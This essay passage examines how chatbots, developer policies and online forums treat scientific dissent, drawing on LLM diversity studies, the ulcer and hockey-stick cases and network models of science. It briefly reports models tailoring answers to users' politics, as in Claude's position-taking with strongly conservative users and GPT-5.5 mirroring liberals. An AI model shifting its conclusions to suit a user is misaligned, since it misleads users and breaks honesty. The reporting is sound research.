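A model can give correct answers and still show users very little of what is known. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) measures this by estimating the full set of valid answers to a question and counting how many of them a model produces. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know about 200. When asked 100 times for something about a famous physicist, they named only about 6% of the physicists on Wikipedia's list, and most often chose Einstein.

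The models typically named only two to four different people in ten attempts, but named many more when the researchers asked for alternatives. Increasing the randomness of the output added little variety by itself. Repeatedly asking for new answers also produced invalid ones, which made up 71% of the names from one older model, Qwen 2.5. Someone who keeps asking a chatbot for further objections to a medical treatment may similarly get objections that no researcher has made.

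Kirsten and colleagues cite two related studies from 2025. Liwei Jiang and others found that models gave similar answers to open-ended requests from real users. Dustin Wright and others found that newer models gave a wider range of factual claims than older ones, but a narrower range than a web search.

The results on proofs and physicists don't involve scientific disagreement, so they can't show that chatbots hide dissent. But they suggest that leaving dissent out is more likely to matter. If 30% of specialists doubt a treatment, a person who asks several doctors has a good chance of hearing the doubt. A chatbot that always gives its most likely answer could hide it from millions of people. Kirsten and colleagues don't think models should always offer as much variety as possible, and a patient who needs the standard dose of a drug is better off with one clear answer.

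### What developers want their models to do

In its February 2025 revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI adopted a principle of "intellectual freedom", which *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains as letting people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. Timoneda notes that by December 2025 the section on political subjects had the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that OpenAI doesn't want models to choose which instructions to follow based on the company's own view of what is good for society.

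OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, which include honesty and transparency, human agency, and faithfulness to human intent. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI treats a user's instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what that user values. For scientific questions, it matters whether the user is giving an instruction or an opinion. Someone who asks for the best case against statins should get a one-sided answer, but someone who mentions distrusting statins and asks whether they work has not requested one.

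Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even where governments or scientific institutions officially hold a different view. It describes giving vague answers to avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice", and asks Claude to present multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It also asks Claude to avoid pushing its many users towards the same opinions. Businesses that build products on Claude can switch off the balanced perspectives, for instance in a tool for practising debates.

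This differs from YouTube's pandemic rule, which treated health authorities' advice as the standard. The difference can favour dissenters or the scientific consensus, depending on what the authorities say. In February 2021, a chatbot that followed the research could have discussed whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to state that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence. A chatbot that deferred to the agency would have had to repeat this, but one that followed the research could still answer that large studies have found no link. The risk is that the model has to assess the evidence itself and may get it wrong.

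Both companies also publish tests of political even-handedness. As Timoneda describes them, OpenAI's uses about 500 prompts with five political slants and grades the answers for bias. Anthropic's uses paired prompts that ask for opposing positions and compares the answers, and the company has scored competitors' models as well as its own. Both tests use single questions and answers, so they can miss what happens after a user has revealed an opinion and pressed for a reply. In Timoneda's longer conversations about abortion, Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. GPT-5.5 gave strongly liberal answers to liberals but moderate ones to conservatives.

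These tests would also be a poor guide to scientific accuracy. Two essays on tax policy, one for each party, should be equally good, but a model that wrote equally convincing factual answers for and against a link between vaccines and autism would pass a test of symmetry while misleading the readers who were told there is a link.

### Government pressure and Grok

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets conditions for the language models that US agencies buy. Models must be "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be ideologically neutral and not favour "dogmas", for which the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. When Anthropic described its work on even-handedness that November, Fortune (2025) linked the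 announcement to the administration's growing campaign against "woke AI".

The requirement to admit uncertainty works well for open disputes, but officials will have to decide which questions are open. The White House and the World Health Organization's advisers disagree about the origin of COVID-19, for example. A company that wants government contracts could find it safer to match the White House's answer than to report the disagreement. The order covers only what agencies buy, but a developer may not want to maintain a separate model for everyone else.

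xAI had already tried to build an alternative. Its leaders presented Grok as a correction to chatbots they considered "woke". They promised in 2023 to make it more neutral after an audit found that it leaned left, and by 2025 its answers to a fixed set of political questions had moved to the right, according to research that Timoneda cites. A developer may have good reason to correct a political lean, but in the vaccine test Grok 4.3 was the least accurate of the six models even when the user had expressed no opinion. The test can't show whether the political changes caused this.

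In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by Grok, to compete with Wikipedia, which Musk considers biased. Harold Triedman, who also worked on *MILLSTONE*, and Alexios Mantzarlis compared the two soon afterwards. They found that Grokipedia had taken much of its content from Wikipedia but cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. Grokipedia's sources also fared worse in outside researchers' ratings, which matters because Musk's supporters may dispute the editors' judgement. Unreliable sources give readers less reason to trust an article, though they don't prove it wrong.

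### A fair answer to each kind of question

Suppose one user asks a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism, and another asks whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Both suspect that officials are hiding something. The table shows what a fair answer to each question might contain.

| | Do vaccines cause autism? | Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No | Nobody knows for certain, though the WHO's advisers think the available evidence favours spread from animals |
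| Why people suspect it | Parents often first notice signs of autism at about the age when children are vaccinated, and a fraudulent study claimed a link | The outbreak began in a city where laboratories studied bat coronaviruses, and nobody has found the animal that passed on the virus |
| Main evidence | Large studies have found no higher rate of autism among vaccinated children | Many of the first known cases had links to a market that sold live animals, but China has withheld data on early cases and laboratories |
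| Expert opinion | Specialists overwhelmingly reject a link | Qualified people disagree, and the CIA favours a research-related origin with low confidence |
| What could change the answer | Large, careful studies that found a difference and that other teams could repeat | Laboratory records, data on the first patients, or an infected animal from the right place and time |

The answer about COVID-19 should also address an accidental leak and deliberate engineering separately, since a user who asks about a "lab leak" may mean either.

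Equal space would mislead the first user by suggesting that two comparable groups of scientists disagree. It would also be arbitrary for the second, because a dispute can be open without the evidence being evenly balanced. The chatbot should instead give each position enough space to explain the best reasons for it, and say plainly which way the evidence leans and how strongly.

Word count is a bad measure of how much weight an answer gives a view. A good answer about autism might spend most of its length on the mistaken claim that vaccines cause it, because explaining why the timing misleads parents takes space. In the answer about COVID-19, the case for a laboratory accident might need a number of words out of proportion to its expert support, because much of it concerns missing records. Equal space makes sense when the user asks for it, as a student preparing for a debate might.

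The chatbot can still adapt its explanation to the person. It might begin with the withheld data for someone who distrusts officials, and with the market for someone who has never heard of it. But if it tells one of them that the evidence favours an animal origin and the other that it favours a laboratory origin, it has changed its conclusion to suit at least one of them.

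## Stomach ulcers and climate denial: when filtering dissent harms inquiry and when it helps

A platform that is biased against a dissenting view can do science little harm, for instance if researchers ignore the platform, while one that treats every view alike can still help a bad argument waste scientists' time. Philosophers who study how scientific communities reach conclusions have debated when dissent helps, and two of their main examples are stomach ulcers and climate denial. Most specialists once dismissed the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, but it turned out to be right. Climate denial has taken up years of researchers' time without overturning the finding it attacks.

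### The bacterial theory of ulcers

From the late nineteenth century, some doctors suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, while others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, examined 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and found no bacteria in their stomach linings. But he had used a stain unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria.

For about three decades, doctors treated ulcers mostly by trying to control stomach acid. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. In 1979 the pathologist Robin Warren saw spiral bacteria in a human stomach. His colleague Barry Marshall later drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that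 the bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause of ulcers.

*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) strongly suggests that researchers had mostly dropped the bacterial theory of ulcers before Palmer published the study usually said to have persuaded them to. Of the 162 English-language articles it examined on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those in any detail, whereas 145 contained the word "acid" or a related term. The search covered a single database and may have missed some papers.

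Doctors had several reasons to doubt that bacteria caused ulcers. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others couldn't reproduce their results. Surgeons had found that cutting a nerve that controls acid secretion worked well, and many doctors thought stress was responsible. Lykoudis's work does seem to have been suppressed, but by then the bacterial theory had already lost most of its support without anyone hiding it.

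Radomski and colleagues also doubt that publicity alone could have made Palmer's mistake so damaging, because publicity also brings more readers who might spot the flaw. Two researchers had already warned about the staining method in a paper that Palmer cited.

### Zollman's model of a community that gives up too soon

Even if ulcers are a poor example, a community could in principle abandon a good theory because everyone saw the same misleading result. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) simulated this on a computer and found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's experiments, though it then takes longer to reach the right answer. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) describe both that model and a more flexible version from 2010 in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*.

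In the model, a group of doctors chooses between two treatments. In each round, every doctor gives all their patients the treatment they currently think is better. They count the cures, hear the results of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs. Nobody uses the treatment they think is worse just to learn about it, so if everyone drops a treatment, no further evidence about it appears.

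In the 2010 version, two numbers, α and β, describe what a doctor believes about a treatment. They work like a memory of earlier patients, α of whom recovered and β of whom didn't. After hearing of s cures among n new patients, the doctor updates the estimate:

expected cure rate = (α + s) / (α + β + n)

Suppose six doctors treat ten patients each per round. A new antibiotic actually cures 60% of patients, and the doctors know that the old drug cures 50%. They all start with α = 3 and β = 2, so they expect the antibiotic to cure 60% and they all try it. Only 29 of the 60 patients recover, a result so low that it or worse would occur less than 5% of the time.

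If all six share their results, each gets an estimate of (3 + 29) / (5 + 60), or 49%. They all go back to the old drug, and since nobody is using the antibiotic any more, they never discover their mistake.

Now suppose the doctors sit in a circle and hear only from the colleague on each side.

| Doctor | Own cures, out of 10 | Cures the doctor knows of, out of 30 | New estimate | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
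| 1 | 3 | 12 | 43% | Old drug |
| 2 | 4 | 11 | 40% | Old drug |
| 3 | 4 | 14 | 49% | Old drug |
| 4 | 6 | 17 | 57% | Antibiotic |
| 5 | 7 | 18 | 60% | Antibiotic |
| 6 | 5 | 15 | 51% | Antibiotic |

Three doctors keep using the antibiotic. If it cures six in ten patients from then on, doctor 3 sees enough good results from doctor 4 to return to it after the second round. Doctor 1 returns to it after the fourth round and doctor 2 after the fifth.

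Stubbornness can have the same effect. If the doctors had started with α = 30 and β = 20, they would still have expected a 60% cure rate, but the bad first round would have lowered their estimate only to 54%. All six would have continued with the antibiotic even while sharing everything.

Too much stubbornness is harmful when the new treatment is worse. Suppose the antibiotic cures only 40% of patients, and the doctors start with α = 300 and β = 200. With typical results, they would need nine rounds to give it up if they shared everything and 17 if they sat in the circle. In the 2010 simulations, groups that were both very stubborn and poorly connected often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. A community therefore needs disagreement to last long enough for a fair test and then end.

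This does not support hiding minority views, because doctors in the circle hear less about everyone's results, whichever treatment those results favour. If a journal instead refused to print anything from doctors 4, 5 and 6 after the first round, doctors 1, 2 and 3 would use the old drug forever.

### Why less communication rarely helps

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the 2007 model with many other settings, at least 10,000 times per setting. The original simulations had compared treatments that succeed 50% and 50.1% of the time. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

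Larger groups also gained little from limiting communication. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, fully connected groups reached the truth in 99.12% of runs and circles in 100%, but the connected groups took an average of 20 rounds and the circles 1,977. Limiting communication helped most when the treatments were nearly equal, the group was small and each researcher had little data.

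In other models, however, more communication helps when researchers sometimes test the option they think is worse. It also helps in a model by Holman and Bruner in which some members are only trying to win the rest over to their view. Still, two laboratory experiments found some evidence for an effect like Zollman's, so it may not be only a product of the simulations.

Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better ways to prevent a premature consensus, such as having some researchers keep working on the less promising theory, or requiring more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. In their 2016 draft, *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner more bluntly called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation".

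If the model applies to real science at all, the danger of giving up too soon is greatest in open disputes with little data and much smaller for settled findings.

### How dissent can hold science back

In 1998 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published a graph of northern hemisphere temperatures since 1400. People called it the hockey stick because its line turns sharply upward in the twentieth century. In 2003 Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, published a paper that claimed to invalidate the graph. In a second paper in 2005, they argued that a statistical choice had produced the graph's shape. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, say that the first paper used an incorrect version of the data and that the second discarded a real pattern as noise.

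These objections were received better outside science. After the Wall Street Journal published an article sympathetic to them, Joe Barton, who chaired the energy committee of the US House of Representatives, sent letters demanding Mann's funding sources, computer code and research history. Barton went on to hold hearings on the graph even though a report by the US National Academy of Sciences had supported it, with high confidence for the past 400 years and less for earlier centuries.

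Biddle and Leuschner argue that dissent of this sort slows research because scientists lose time answering objections they have already answered, and others may avoid a subject or weaken their conclusions for fear of similar treatment. Mann described the demands as a "major time sink" that also required legal advice.

It is less certain that fear of attacks has made climate scientists more cautious in general. Several studies found that reports by the UN's climate panel had underestimated emissions and sea-level rise, and some scientists have said they worded claims cautiously to avoid attacks. But scientists are generally more reluctant to raise a false alarm than to miss a danger, which could also explain the low estimates. Biddle and Leuschner accept that the question needs more research, and their account of the attacks relies heavily on Mann's own book.

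Public dissent may also change how scientists describe their results. *Are Cops on the Science Beat?*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that constant talk of a "pause" in global warming may have led climate researchers to adopt the word even though the statistical evidence for a pause was weak.

### Four conditions for harmful dissent

Biddle and Leuschner build their test on inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. People should demand stronger evidence that a drug is safe than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug would be worse. They conclude that dissent from a hypothesis harms inquiry if it meets all four of these conditions:

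1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established scientific standards.
3. The research protects producers from the cost of a false alarm by exposing the public to more danger.
4. Producers bear most of one risk and the public bears most of the other.

Research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, shows how a study's design can shift risk onto the public. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found an association with harm, but none of the industry-funded ones did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A resembles. This made them more likely to miss a real danger, though less likely to raise a false alarm. It also broke the toxicological standard of choosing animals that respond to the kind of chemical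 being tested.

A bad paper attacking Einstein's theory of relativity would break scientific standards too, but physicists could ignore it because no powerful group would gain from spreading it. Biddle and Leuschner therefore say that their conditions predict harm only in societies like ours, where well-funded networks promote convenient research. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* goes further and argues that skewed research and effective ways of spreading it to the public are central to the harm, while severe consequences and outside agendas only contribute to it.

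### Can anyone apply such conditions reliably?

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue that Biddle and Leuschner's conditions about producers miss some harmful dissent. They point out that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who question childhood vaccines, are acting against the interests of drug companies. Neither case fits the conditions, though both kinds of dissent have done great harm. Miller replies on Biddle and Leuschner's behalf that they never claimed to cover every case, but agrees that missing such clear ones makes the conditions much less useful.

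De Melo-Martín and Intemann also argue that the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard. The dispute over the hockey stick graph, for example, was partly about what counted as signal and what counted as noise. A moderator who knew enough to settle such a disagreement would have little need for the four conditions.

Looking for financial motives doesn't solve the problem. In a review of the 2018 book *The Fight against Doubt*, Furman gives two of its examples. Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, who once chaired the UN's climate panel, has investments in alternative energy. A rule against financial interests would exclude both men along with scientists paid by tobacco companies.

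Some breaches are easier to recognise. Miller describes an industry researcher who fed ladybirds genetically modified maize and found that almost all of them had died after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the maize safe. Anyone can object to this without a theory of dissent, but a reader who knew only about the second experiment would have seen nothing wrong.

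Filters can also block sound research when people worry too much about how the public will read it. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Science Police* quotes a reviewer who opposed a paper showing that the number of species had risen in many places. The reviewer admitted the paper was careful to say it was about local changes, but feared the media would report that biodiversity wasn't declining. *Nature* rejected the paper, though the reviewer's comments alone don't show why. Another journal soon published it without causing public confusion.

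In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), de Melo-Martín and Intemann call targeting dissent "both misguided and dangerous". They think society can tolerate a lot of bad dissent as long as people trust scientists. Their main example is Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president from 1999 to 2008, who suspected mainstream AIDS researchers of racism and turned to dissenting scientists. Furman puts the number of avoidable deaths that followed at 330,000.

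Distrust explains why Mbeki looked outside mainstream science, but the dissenting scientists gave him a respectable theory to support that distrust, so both probably mattered. Filtering dissent might have made the theory harder to find, but it could also have made him more suspicious. Facebook similarly risked increasing suspicion when it banned the claim that COVID-19 was man-made and then allowed it again.

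### Mill on hearing error and Longino on answering it

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic case for hearing unpopular opinions. A silenced opinion may be true or partly true. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it will forget the reasons for believing the truth. Mill worried about social pressure as well as government censorship, so his argument also applies to hostile forum users who vote down unpopular views.

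Lykoudis's idea that antibiotics could treat stomach ulcers was unwelcome but true. Mill also defended the expression of false opinions, and that defence applies only partly to attacks on the hockey stick graph of past temperatures. Biddle and Leuschner accept that even poor research can start a useful discussion, and defending the graph may have helped people understand how strong the evidence was. But climate scientists learn little from answering the same objection repeatedly.

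Mill also thought the setting mattered. He would let a newspaper say that corn dealers starve the poor, but would allow someone to be punished for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. By the same reasoning, a forum could host criticism of Mann's statistics and still ban users who posted his home address alongside it.

The philosopher Helen Longino argues that a scientific community should provide places for criticism and take it seriously, but that critics must also respond to the answers they get. On this view, as Miller summarises it, dissent becomes inappropriate when dissenters continue without taking up criticism of their own position. By this standard, politicians who kept repeating the case against the hockey stick look worse than McIntyre and McKitrick, who at least returned with a new argument.

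The difficulty is deciding who judges whether a critic has really responded. A dissenter may think the answer was inadequate, and may be right. Kirstin Borgerson, defending Longino, suggests separating the certainty people need to act from the certainty they need to claim knowledge. If governments could act on good but incomplete evidence, companies would gain less by manufacturing doubt. Miller replies that scientists still need a way to decide when they can stop engaging with a critic.

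### What follows for a public forum

In Zollman's model, dissenters are valuable because they produce evidence that nobody else would collect. Most members of a public forum don't run experiments. A popular thread about antibiotics for ulcers in 1960 would have helped research only if it had reached someone able to test them or had gathered patient reports that doctors hadn't seen. The model therefore gives a weaker reason to protect dissent on a forum than in a laboratory or a journal.

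Biddle and Leuschner's argument also applies differently outside a research community, because their conditions concern dissenting research, and someone who asks on a forum whether the hockey stick is reliable hasn't done any. A forum can still help spread skewed research, which is part of how dissent does damage. The argument therefore gives moderators more reason to act against a campaign promoting a discredited study than to remove questions about it. Even then, moderators could do little about newspapers and congressional hearings, which caused much of Mann's trouble.

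De Melo-Martín and Intemann's objection applies more strongly to forums, because volunteers and company reviewers have less time and expertise than the philosophers and scientists who disagree about these cases. The harm from their mistakes depends on the subject. Suppose moderators judge 90% of posts correctly. Among 1,000 posts rejecting a settled finding, perhaps ten make a point worth keeping, so the moderators would remove 891 bad posts and one good one. Among 1,000 dissenting posts in an open dispute, where half are worth keeping, they would remove 450 bad posts and 50 good ones. They would probably also make more mistakes in an open dispute, because the experts disagree.

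Longino's requirement may be easier to turn into a rule. It depends on people sharing some standards of evidence, which they may not in a public forum. But moderators can often tell, without deciding who is right, whether someone has engaged with a reply. They could allow an objection and later remove the tenth identical copy from a user who has ignored every answer. To be fair, they would have to apply the same rule to a supporter of the consensus who keeps pasting the same rebuttal.

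A rule like that should apply to the person, not the objection, because many new readers will sincerely raise an old point for the first time. If moderators link to an earlier answer instead of deleting the question, the newcomer can learn why scientists reject the claim, and not just that the forum doesn't allow it.
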